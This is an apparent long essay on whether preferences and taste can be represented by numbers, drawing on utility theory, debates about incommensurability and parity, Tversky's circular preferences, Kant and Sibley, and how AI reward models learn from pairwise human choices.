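# Whether Machines Can Have Preferences That Cannot Be Quantified, and How Far Data Can Represent One Person's Values

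## What it means to say that a preference cannot be quantified

To quantify a preference is to represent it with numbers, so that what a person favours gets a higher number than what she would pass over. Economists have done this for more than a century, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do it on a large scale by training their systems partly on records of what people chose. Many people still believe that some preferences, especially those called taste, cannot be quantified. If they are right, data cannot represent what an individual values, and a machine that learns from data lacks something that people have.

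### The dispute over taste and AI

This belief became common in the technology industry in early 2026. AI tools had become good at writing software from instructions in plain language, and programmers were wondering how they could remain indispensable. *Is taste the one thing AI can't replace?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, suggests an answer: "Maybe with something impossible to quantify". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in February that taste "is a new core skill". The same month, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that once anyone can make anything, people will stand out by what they choose to make. *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in Fortune, collects these statements, along with advice from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people without technical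 training could join the company as recruiters, a job in which taste matters.

The word "unquantifiable" comes from Tobi Lütke, co-founder of the e-commerce company Shopify. Celine Nguyen's essay *Why We Like Things* (Asterisk, August 2026) quotes him as "comfortable with the unquantifiable things, such as tastes, quality, passion, love, hate". Nguyen contrasts him with an earlier style of management, exemplified by the Google executive who had her team test 41 shades of blue on users.

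Nguyen also reports the doubts of Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar. He argues that language models, the programs behind chatbots, already take in judgments of taste from literary criticism and from people's ratings of the models' answers. He hears anxiety in the claim that judgment is the last thing left to humans, since it comes from executives whose own products take over skilled work. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, put the objection more bluntly in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes: "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it." Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, expects the talk about taste to fade as talk of "prompt engineering" did. Journalists had recently called prompt engineering, the knack of wording requests to a model, the profession of the future. Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, was still asking in November whether taste is the last protection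 against being replaced, and suspected that his own unusual way of working gives him some protection.

### Taste, good taste and preference

A good deal of the disagreement comes from using the word "taste" in two senses. Nguyen complains that people who invoke taste often fail to explain what it is, and her own essay contains a clear example of each sense. She always orders the cardamom pastry in cafés, a habit she picked up from a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home. Liking cardamom takes no skill, and it is taste in the sense of a person's likes and dislikes in food, music, prose, design and the like. She can also name three typefaces that suit a long text, because she spent her adolescence looking at thousands of posters, magazines and websites and later had teachers and colleagues correct her work. That is good taste, a skill in judging such things.

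Brockman, Graham, Altman and Lütke are talking about taste as a skill. Lütke says, in remarks collected by the website Farnam Street, that people with great taste "have done enormous amounts of reps at something". Jamey Gannon, a designer whom The Star interviewed, doubts that she could teach anyone to have taste, but she promises better taste within a year to anyone who watches every Wes Anderson film, spends an hour a day on Pinterest and works on a personal style. That sounds like a skill that comes with practice. Skill in choosing products also seems quantifiable. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told the same reporter that taste in product design is about anticipating what people want. By that definition, a company can measure a designer's taste by counting how often the designer was right about what people wanted.

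In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, the critic Kyle Chayka thinks that AI companies use the word to make unloved products look humane, which he calls "taste-washing". He also discusses a New York Times quiz in which nearly half of the readers preferred passages by an AI system to passages from well-known literature. Chayka replies that life online may have warped people's ability to exercise taste at all. His reply questions whether the readers have good taste, but the quiz measured what they liked, and people with poor judgment have preferences as definite as anyone's.

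A preference is narrower than either. To prefer something is to favour it over another option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard form as "Agent A prefers X to Y" and separates this comparison from judgments about one thing alone, such as "X is good". A person can prefer one of two songs whether they like both or dislike both. People show their taste through their preferences, and it is the preferences that economists and AI developers put into numbers.

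### Order and strength

Suppose that a diner prefers ramen to pizza, pizza to lentil soup, and ramen to lentil soup. We can represent these preferences by assigning 3 to ramen, 2 to pizza and 1 to soup. This assignment is a utility function, which means that a preferred option always gets a higher number and equally liked options get the same number. Changing ramen's number to 100 keeps the dishes in the same order, so 100, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 3, 2 and 1. The numbers −7, −8 and −500 would also work. Assigning 100 to ramen and 2 to pizza does not mean that she likes ramen fifty times as much, because the numbers represent only the order of her preferences.

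In *Preferences and utility*, a chapter of their economics textbook, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) treat a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire that compares the options pair by pair. They point out that these answers show how she ranks the options but not how strongly she feels about them.

Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, and assumed that people chose whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this argument with making preference, rather than pleasure, the basic notion of the social sciences. The economists who made ordinal utility standard therefore began with much the same suspicion as the layman, that enjoyment cannot be measured in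 numbers.

Strength of preference can have numbers too, but it takes more to get them. The usual method, which Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, uses gambles. Offer the diner a choice between pizza for certain and a ticket that brings ramen with probability $p$ and lentil soup otherwise. If $p$ is high she takes the ticket, if it is low she keeps the pizza, and somewhere in between lies a value at which she does not mind either way. At that value

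$$u(\text{pizza}) = p \cdot u(\text{ramen}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{soup}).$$

If a diner is indifferent between pizza for certain and an even chance of ramen or soup, pizza sits midway between the other two. Scores of 3 for ramen, 2 for pizza and 1 for soup then fit her preferences, while 100, 2 and 1 do not. The second set would fit a diner who is indifferent when the chance of ramen is one in 99, and to whom pizza is barely better than soup. As on the Celsius scale, the gaps between numbers are meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary and "twice as good" is meaningless. The method assumes that her choices among gambles are consistent. A sceptic can also object that a cautious diner will choose the certain pizza however much she loves ramen, so the numbers mix liking with a dislike of risk.

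A person who says no number could express how much she loves a song may well be right about the strength of her preference. But she may still rank that song above another without hesitation, and numbers can represent that ranking.

### When a ranking can have numbers

If a person ranks any finite list of options completely and consistently, a utility function can represent the order of her preferences. Her ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, she prefers one or likes both equally. It is consistent, or transitive, if whenever she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

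To prove this, we can score each option by counting the options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If she prefers A to B, consistency means that A's count includes every option in B's count. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A scores higher. If she likes A and B equally, their scores match. The three dishes score 3, 2 and 1.

Real people do break the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green one, and the third to the first for its blue one, and in each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive. Her preferences form a circle, so we cannot give each box a number such that she always prefers the box with the higher one. In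 a milder case, there are a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. The drinker likes neighbouring cups equally because she cannot taste the difference, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. An ordinary utility function cannot represent these preferences either, but numbers still can if we say that she prefers one cup to another only when their numbers differ by more than a fixed amount, which stands for the smallest difference she can taste.

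A further exception arises with infinite lists. The economist Gérard Debreu published it in 1954, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explains it. Suppose a wine judge ranks by aroma and uses sweetness only to break ties, and both qualities vary continuously. Her ranking is complete and consistent, but no utility function can represent it. Each level of aroma would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the degrees of sweetness, and there are more levels of aroma than separate stretches that fit on the line. Any actual wine list is finite, so the recipe works for her as it does for everyone else.

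The result holds whatever the options are and whatever the person's reasons for ranking them. An unexplained preference for Schubert over Brahms fits the conditions as well as a preference for the cheaper train ticket. Calling a preference a matter of taste therefore does not by itself show that numbers cannot represent it. An objector has to show that the person leaves some options unranked or that her preferences run in a circle, or else argue that something other than the ranking cannot be quantified.

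### Where the numbers enter AI

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and writes by choosing one continuation after another. Developers first fit it to a very large amount of existing text. They then commonly show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, and use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of such methods, points out that they assume a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences. One consequence is that the reward model ranks every pair of answers, including pairs that no rater could rank, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

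### Five claims in one phrase

"Cannot be quantified" runs together five different claims. Each needs its own argument, since one can be true while the others are false.

The most mathematical version of the claim is that no single scale orders the options, because the person's ranking of them is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good, the two are incommensurable, and no utility function can represent her attitude to them. Establishing this requires ruling out that she has not thought about it long enough.

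Others mean that the preference cannot be stated as rules. Nguyen mentions a venture capitalist who went to the music producer Rick Rubin for advice on "intuitions…that I cannot explain to anyone". In the blog post *Taste Is Not a Moat*, an engineer grants that people often cannot say why they prefer one design to another, but still doubts that taste will remain a human advantage. The diner can still rank her three dishes without giving a reason. The lack of rules is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to write the preference down by hand, but it does not by itself answer Shumer's retort, which is about learning from examples.

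A third claim is that people have no settled preference before they are asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some authors think people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise hold that people build preferences out of reasons and values. Suppose that the diner ranks ramen first when the menu shows prices and last when it does not. Each ranking can be represented by numbers, but it is unclear whether either set describes an attitude she held before she opened the menu. Only evidence about how people's answers change with the way they are asked can settle that.

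A different claim is that no feasible amount of data recovers one person's preference. The preference may be complete and perfectly stable, but too much data is needed to learn it. A thousand songs make 499,500 pairs. A consistent listener can skip most of them, because some answers settle others, but a full ranking without ties still takes roughly 8,500 comparisons. Google could test shades of blue because it could spread the work over many users, but their combined clicks may reveal little about any one of them. Emily Segal, a brand consultant quoted in The Star, thinks the technology industry's hurried pursuit of good taste leaves out personal idiosyncrasy.

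More data would not solve every problem of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her preferences and a person who has the opposite preferences and acts against them. They also showed that favouring simpler explanations does not tell the two apart. Anyone who infers preferences from choices therefore has to assume something about how people choose. This limit applies to a friend guessing at someone's tastes as much as to a machine.

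The last claim is that only a being that feels can have the preference. An article on the Greek news site Newsbomb, *Γιατί οι tech bros έχουν πλέον εμμονή με το «γούστο»*, supports it with Voltaire, who held that taste requires one to feel beauty as well as to see and know it, and adds that no AI model can feel. IMD's business-school column *AI may write the recipe, but only we can taste the food* (2026) puts the claim in everyday terms in its title. The claim has little to do with numbers. A weather station records the heat of an afternoon without feeling it, and a model might similarly predict every choice the diner makes without having any preference about dinner. If some machine did feel, being able to write its preferences as numbers would not be evidence that it lacked them, since the diner's preferences can be written as numbers too.

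## When options cannot be placed on one scale

A person may think about two options for a long time, understand both, and still prefer neither. She may be indifferent between them, or they may be incommensurable for her, in which case no utility function represents her attitude. Indifference and incommensurability can feel alike, so philosophers and economists tell them apart by slightly improving one option and checking whether she now prefers it.

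### The small-improvement test

Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student of his in occupied France who could either try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces or stay at home with his mother, who badly needed him. Suppose that the student prefers neither option. Then he hears of a slightly safer route to Britain, which he prefers to the old one. If he had been indifferent between taking the old route and staying at home, he would now prefer the safer route to staying at home. But he is probably as torn as before, which would mean that he was not indifferent to begin with.

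We can also see this by trying to assign numbers to the options. The student has no preference between the old route and staying at home, so both must get the same number, say 5. He prefers the safer route to the old one, so the safer route must get more than 5. But that would mean he also prefers the safer route to staying at home, and he does not.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives a lighter example. A traveller is choosing between Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and Lisbon, which is cheaper. If she were indifferent, five euros off the Lisbon hotel would make her choose Lisbon, just as one cent off would decide between two identical tins of soup. But she may well welcome the discount and still be undecided. Her preferences have the same structure as the student's, although Wang thinks a coin toss would be reasonable in her case and would often seem unfitting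 in a case like the student's.

People can compare different kinds of things, so the difference between cost and beauty does not by itself explain the trouble. Wang points out that a shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. People can also have an obvious preference between options that have nothing in common, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

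The test can wrongly indicate that options cannot be placed on one scale. One example is the coffee drinker who likes less sugar but notices only differences of more than 50 grains. She prefers a cup with 1 grain to a cup with 60, but she can't tell either from a cup with 30. Improving the 60-grain cup to 1 grain therefore doesn't make it better to her than the 30-grain cup, even though one number per cup and a threshold fully represent her preferences. We can rule this out by repeating the improvement. If a threshold were the only problem, two noticeable improvements would be enough, because together they move an option up by more than two thresholds, and it started at most one threshold below the other option. So if a traveller notices every five-euro discount and is still undecided after ten of them, a threshold alone can't explain the indecision.

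### Why neither option wins

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the test in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. They were concerned with preferences. In the 1980s, philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit applied the test to value, meaning whether one option is better than another regardless of what anyone prefers. Most of the later debate is about value, and its conclusions don't always apply to preferences.

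The simplest explanation is ignorance. Perhaps joining the Free French is better than staying, or worse, or exactly as good, and the student doesn't know which. Philosophers call this view epistemicism. Wang, who describes it as a minority position, replies that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, and the choice would still be hard. Andersson and Herlitz, in the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, add that asking friends or experts doesn't help in such cases. These replies work if the student's supposed ignorance is about the consequences, but a defender of epistemicism can still say that he doesn't know how much each consequence matters, which he couldn't learn from any forecast. Even if the defender is right about value, the student has no preference until he finds out, so a utility function that recorded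 the true values of his options would not represent his preferences.

Raz thinks that the student's knowledge lacks nothing, and that options like these cannot be compared at all. His example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. He also argues that some good things depend on our refusal to make comparisons. Someone offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month is usually indignant, and Raz thinks that people are capable of such companionship only if they believe it is incommensurable with money. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anybody who took the money would be acting against reason. Ruth Chang objects that, on this view, incommensurability would depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

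Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options can be compared, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover all the possibilities. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To show that they can still be compared, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor before, and so on back to Michelangelo.

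Chang's argument looks much like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing all the grains does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that her argument rests on the same mistake, because "comparable with" is as vague as "heap". If he is right, the series of sculptors does not refute Raz, but parity might still exist, since the objection removes only one argument for it.

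John Broome thinks vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. In his chapter of the collection, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those near the purple end are not, but for some in the middle it is vague whether they are redder. The student's journey could similarly range from nearly hopeless to nearly certain to succeed. Leaving is definitely worse than staying at one end and definitely better at the other, and in between it is vague which is better. A slightly safer route moves the student only a little way along the vague stretch, so it is still vague whether leaving is better. Espinoza (2008) similarly argues in *The small improvement argument* that the test cannot distinguish incomparable options from vaguely related ones.

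Broome used to have a stronger argument that ruled out every explanation except vagueness. It relied on the principle that if Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it isn't definite that France is no better than Ireland, then France is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample in his own holiday plans. He prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and beyond that he doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large, but also that it is definitely worse than China, and therefore definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle is false in general, although he still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

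Chang replies to Broome that we can settle vague questions by decree. If it is vague whether Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and that settles the question. But if someone torn between investment banking and interior design decides to count banking as the better career, she still hasn't found out how the two compare. Defenders of vagueness have suggested that the question only seems open because so much depends on a career. Chang answers with a teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Very little depends on the answer, but a decree still doesn't settle the question. Such cases are common in I-know-it-when-I-see-it judgments of taste, and her objection seems to me stronger there than you would expect from Broome's comparison with colours.

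We usually judge options by several criteria, and Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that options can be incommensurable because there is often no single right way to weigh those criteria. Each acceptable set of weights produces a complete ranking. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every acceptable ranking, and the two are incommensurable if the rankings disagree about which is better. In a passage that Wang quotes, they compare a person who is torn to a jury whose members have somewhat different preferences.

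Mathematically, this is close to Broome's view, since a vague "better" also corresponds to a set of complete rankings, one for each way of making the word precise. But when the rankings of Lisbon and Barcelona conflict, Broome holds that it is neither true nor false that Lisbon is better, while Hájek and Rabinowicz hold that it is false, because "better" requires every ranking to agree.

### Lisbon and Barcelona in numbers

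Suppose that the traveller gives Barcelona 4 points for cost and 8 for beauty, and Lisbon 8 for cost and 4 for beauty. A higher cost score means a cheaper trip, and the scale has no upper limit. If $w$ is the weight on beauty, each city's total is

$$w \cdot \text{beauty} + (1-w) \cdot \text{cost}.$$

She finds any weight on beauty from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable. The totals are as follows.

| Option | Cost | Beauty | Total at $w=0.4$ | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=0.6$ |
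|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Lisbon, small discount | 8.5 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.25 | 5.8 |
| Lisbon, large discount | 10.5 | 4 | 7.9 | 7.25 | 6.6 |

Lisbon scores higher if beauty has a weight of 0.4, and Barcelona scores higher if it has a weight of 0.6, so the cities are incommensurable for her. The small discount raises Lisbon's score at every weight, but Barcelona still scores higher at 0.6. With the large discount, or any other that raises Lisbon's cost score above 10, Lisbon scores higher throughout the range.

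Using the middle weight, 0.5, would misrepresent the traveller. The two cities would tie at 6.0, and the five-euro discount would break the tie, but the real traveller is not indifferent between the cities, and five euros would not persuade them.

The table also shows that some incommensurable options are closer to having an order than others. If we count all the weights between 0.4 and 0.6 equally, Lisbon wins at half of them before the discount, at about 65 per cent after the small discount, and at nearly 90 per cent with a cost score of 9.5. Hájek and Rabinowicz would call Lisbon "almost better" at some point near the top of the scale. They compare Einstein's genius with that of various composers. Choosing between Einstein and Bach is very hard, but the choice is a little easier with Chopin, easier again with Schumann, and not hard at all with Salieri.

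They developed these degrees to solve a paradox about the value of very large populations. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, argue that the solution has a serious drawback, though they consider the degrees themselves an advance. A more relevant worry for the traveller is that the ends of her range are suspiciously exact. She probably could not say why a weight of 0.6 is acceptable and 0.61 is not. The ends may themselves be vague, in which case Broome's explanation and the weights would both help explain her case.

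### Preferences that run in a circle

The traveller's preferences have a gap, but some people have a preference between every two options and still cannot be described by a utility function. Their preferences run in a circle, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky deliberately produced such circles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered volunteers pairs of gambles from a series that began with a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 and ended with an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by one twenty-fourth and cut the prize by 25 cents.

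When the gambles were neighbours, the volunteers tended to ignore the small difference in chance and take the larger prize. When the gambles came from opposite ends, the difference in chance was too big to ignore, and they tended to take the better chance. So they preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.75 gamble, the $4.75 gamble to the $4.50 gamble, and so on down to the $4.00 gamble, which they preferred to the $5.00 gamble. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the $5.00 gamble a higher number than itself. Tversky had picked these volunteers because they showed signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, so we can't infer from his results how common it is. The results do show that circular preferences can come from a simple, predictable way of choosing, not just from carelessness.

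### Strict priority

A wine judge who ranks wines by aroma, and uses sweetness only to break ties, can compare any two wines, and her preferences never form a cycle. But Debreu proved that no utility function can represent those preferences if both qualities vary continuously.

Let aroma and sweetness each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose some utility function $u$ represents her ranking. At any level of aroma $a$, she prefers the sweetest wine to the least sweet, so $u(a,1)$ is greater than $u(a,0)$ and there is an interval between them. The intervals for two levels of aroma cannot overlap, because she prefers even the least sweet wine with the better aroma to the sweetest wine with the worse one. Every interval contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so we can pick a different fraction for each level of aroma. But all the fractions can be put in a single numbered list, and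 Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points between 0 and 1 cannot. There are therefore more levels of aroma than fractions, so $u$ cannot exist.

If the judge instead scores both qualities in whole numbers from 0 to 9, she can multiply the aroma score by ten and add the sweetness score to get a valid utility function.

Once gambles are included, though, strict priority can make strength of preference impossible to measure in the usual way, even with only three options. A vegetarian might prefer a delicious vegetable curry to a dull one, prefer either to beef, and refuse any chance of beef, however small, for a better curry. The usual method looks for a gamble between the delicious curry and beef that is exactly as good for her as the dull curry. If her preferences could be measured this way, she would prefer the gamble to the dull curry when the chance of beef was small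 enough. The method fails because she prefers the dull curry however small that chance is.

Few people have priorities as strict as that. Any kitchen can mix up two orders, so this vegetarian could never choose a restaurant for its better curry if a mix-up were even slightly more likely there. Philosophers still take strict priority seriously in ethics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) want AI systems to give strict priority to shutdown instructions.

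### Whether such preferences can be exploited

Many economists and some philosophers think that a rational person would not have gaps or circles in her preferences, because others could exploit them to take her money. Suppose the person whose preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments run in a circle owns the third box. A trader offers her the second box in exchange for it and one cent, then the first box for another cent, and then the third box for one more. She prefers each new box to the one she has, so she accepts every trade and ends up with her original box and three cents less. Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend the main conditions of standard decision theory in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

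The argument against gaps is less direct. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is rational if no available option is better than the chosen one. Under this rule, the traveller may choose either city. Suppose she has a Lisbon trip with the small discount. She may swap it for Barcelona, since neither is better. She may then swap Barcelona for Lisbon at full price, for the same reason. She now has a worse trip than the one she started with. If the trader then offers to return the discounted trip for a small fee, she will pay it, and he can repeat the cycle.

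But the traveller, unlike the owner of the ornaments, does not prefer Barcelona to the discounted Lisbon trip, or full-price Lisbon to Barcelona. She can refuse both swaps, so the trader cannot be sure of getting her money. She can also protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she had swapped the discounted Lisbon trip for Barcelona, she would then refuse to swap Barcelona for Lisbon at full price.

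This policy makes her choices depend on her past, and some philosophers think the past should not matter. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a chapter against "resolute choice", which means sticking to a plan even when one would now choose differently. He claims to have compelling arguments for completeness and transitivity, but not for continuity, the condition that the vegetarian violates. Broome agrees that an earlier choice need not bind a later one. Suppose the student stays at home when he could have taken the safer route, and the next day leaves by the riskier one. Broome argues that, however we make "better" precise, either the safer route was better than staying or staying was better than the riskier route. So the student definitely chose wrongly at least once, even if we cannot say which choice was wrong. On the second day, he may regret having stayed and be right to leave.

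Chang does not think he has necessarily made a mistake. A person may choose interior design over a banking job with a bonus, and later leave design for a similar banking job without one. She has lost the bonus by changing her mind, but Chang thinks the freedom to change direction, even at a loss, is part of a rational life. Nien-hê Hsieh replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that someone who keeps switching careers has misunderstood what makes a career worth choosing, since success in a career takes continued engagement.

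The replies are convincing enough to show that a person with gaps in her preferences need not lose money. Someone with circular preferences is in a weaker position, because she has to act against a preference to avoid the loss. In both cases, the argument about losing money concerns what preferences a person ought to have. If her preferences are incomplete or circular anyway, the threat of losing money doesn't make it possible to represent them with a utility function.

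### More than one number

In mathematics, a partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. In family descent, for example, a grandmother comes before her daughter and her granddaughter, but neither of two sisters comes before the other.

A set of utility functions can exactly represent such an incomplete ranking of any finite list of options. If a person leaves two options unranked, we can always complete her ranking with either one above the other without creating a cycle. We can collect every complete ranking that respects her preferences and give each one a utility function. She then prefers one option to another exactly when every function gives it a higher number. If she leaves two options unranked, at least two of the functions disagree about which is higher.

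For the traveller, two functions are enough, one with a weight of 0.4 on beauty and one with a weight of 0.6. An option that scores higher than another at both weights also scores higher at every weight in between, because the totals change in a straight line as the weight changes. So we can describe each trip with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Barcelona is (5.6, 6.4), Lisbon is (6.4, 5.6), and Lisbon with the large discount is (7.9, 6.6). She prefers one trip to another if both of its numbers are higher.

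It matters that we keep both numbers and compare them in order. Suppose we instead gave each trip a range and called one trip better only if its whole range lay above the other's. Lisbon would then range from 5.6 to 6.4, and Lisbon with the small discount from 5.8 to 6.7. These ranges overlap, so the discount would not count as an improvement, although the traveller prefers to pay less. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues more generally that such ranges cannot represent options that are on a par.

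Economists have extended the method to gambles. In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped the completeness requirement from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can agree with every preference a person has, but it imposes an order on the options she leaves unranked. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of functions avoids this. Under their conditions, a person finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its average utility, weighted by the probabilities, is at least as high according to every function in the set. The conditions are that her preferences are consistent and continuous, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change her preference between them. The continuity condition excludes the strict vegetarian's preferences.

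A puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare shows what this adds. Suppose the traveller must choose between two tickets whose destinations depend on a coin toss. One sends her to Lisbon on heads and Barcelona on tails, with a small discount either way. The other swaps the cities and charges full price. Both tickets give her an even chance of each city, and the first also saves her money, so Hare thinks that she should take it. The case is puzzling because the two tickets give her incommensurable trips however the coin lands, which may seem to leave her no reason to prefer either. The set of utility functions gives the same answer as Hare, because the discounted ticket has the higher average utility at every acceptable weight.

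Representing strict priority also requires vectors, but with a different rule for comparing them. We can describe each wine by two numbers, one for aroma and one for sweetness, then rank the wines by aroma and use sweetness only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. This represents the wine judge's ranking exactly, even when aroma and sweetness vary continuously and no single number can represent it.

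Circular preferences cannot be represented by a set of utility functions that must all agree before one option counts as better than another, because preferences formed this way never run in a circle. A rule that compares two options at a time can represent them. For Tversky's gambles, the rule picks the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by at least 4/24, in which case it picks the better chance. A majority vote among rankings can also produce a circle. Suppose three rankings order boxes of ornaments A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three rankings then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. If no rule fits, a table with an entry for every pair of options can still record each preference, but with many options it needs far more numbers than a utility function, which needs only one per option.

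## Why taste resists rules and second-hand knowledge

The traveller and the wine judge knew what they were weighing: cost and beauty, or aroma and sweetness. Most people who call taste unquantifiable have a different complaint, which is that they can't say what makes one song better than another and wouldn't take a stranger's word for it. Philosophers of art have turned both parts of this complaint into serious claims. The first is that no rules tell us which things are beautiful or graceful, and the second is that each of us has to judge such things from our own experience of them.

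### Pleasure without proof

Both ideas appear in Immanuel Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant argues that someone who calls a rose beautiful is responding to the pleasure she feels in looking at it, rather than classifying it as she would by calling it a shrub. The basis of her judgment is therefore subjective. One of his section titles, in J. H. Bernard's translation, is "There is no objective principle of taste possible". Such a principle would let us prove that the rose is beautiful by showing that it has features that make anything beautiful. Kant thinks that no such proof can work, because nobody can argue a person into feeling pleasure. He compares the person judging the rose to a diner who still has to taste a dish after hearing that it contains only ingredients he likes.

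According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Kant thinks judgments of beauty must meet two conditions, subjectivity and universality. The second means that beauty is not just whatever pleases each of us. *Is Gastronomy a Medium for Artistic Expression?* (Bordonaba-Plou, 2025) quotes a passage in which Kant explains this. If a man merely finds something agreeable, nobody cares whether others do too. But if he calls it beautiful, he "demands this agreement of them" and thinks that those who disagree lack taste. Kant believes the man is entitled to do so because his pleasure comes from mental powers that everyone shares and does not depend on any private interest in the thing, such as wanting to own it.

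Nobody can enforce the demand that others agree with a judgment of taste. Hannah Arendt, whom Celine Nguyen discusses in her essay on taste, emphasised Kant's remark that a person who judges can only "woo the consent of everyone else". Kant's justification for the demand is also open to doubt. He reasons that people could not share knowledge unless their minds worked alike, and that minds so similar should take pleasure in the same forms. But two people may be similar enough to agree about the boiling point of water and still disagree about Wagner after years of careful listening.

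### Why no description proves that a vase is delicate

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, reached a similar conclusion about rules without relying on pleasure. He examined how people use words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish". By "taste" he meant an ability to notice things, and he expressly set aside questions of personal liking, so his subject is part of what we have been calling good taste. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but some people with perfect eyesight lack the sensitivity to see that it is delicate.

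Sibley agrees that a delicate vase is delicate because of its colours and lines, but he denies that any list of such features could prove that it is delicate. He contrasts "delicate" with "intelligent". We have no exact definition of intelligence either, but if someone masters facts quickly, follows complicated instructions and solves hard chess problems, at some point nobody can deny that she is intelligent. Being good at chess also counts only in favour of intelligence. Similarly, an offer and an acceptance make a valid contract unless there was something like fraud or duress, so once we rule that out, we know the contract is valid.

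However many features of the vase we list, and even if we rule out every angular line and loud colour, we can still reasonably wonder whether it is delicate. It may be insipid, since insipid things are also typically pale, slim and light. The same feature can also help one work and spoil another, as when a regular metre gives one poem its strength and makes another monotonous. In Sibley's view, a richer vocabulary would not help. Even if we had a sample of every shade and every curve, a colour that makes one picture delicate might stop another from being so.

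Sibley allows for some exceptions. A painting of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground cannot be garish, so rules can at least exclude some descriptions. Thinner glassware is often more delicate. He also grants that a sufficiently nasty description of a face, with one eye missing and a wart-covered nose, might prove that it is ugly. He considers such cases marginal, but a critic could ask why a description should sometimes be enough for "ugly" and never for "graceful". His evidence is how competent speakers react to examples. It supports the claim that they always treat the question as open, but doesn't show that no formula could match the answers they give when they look.

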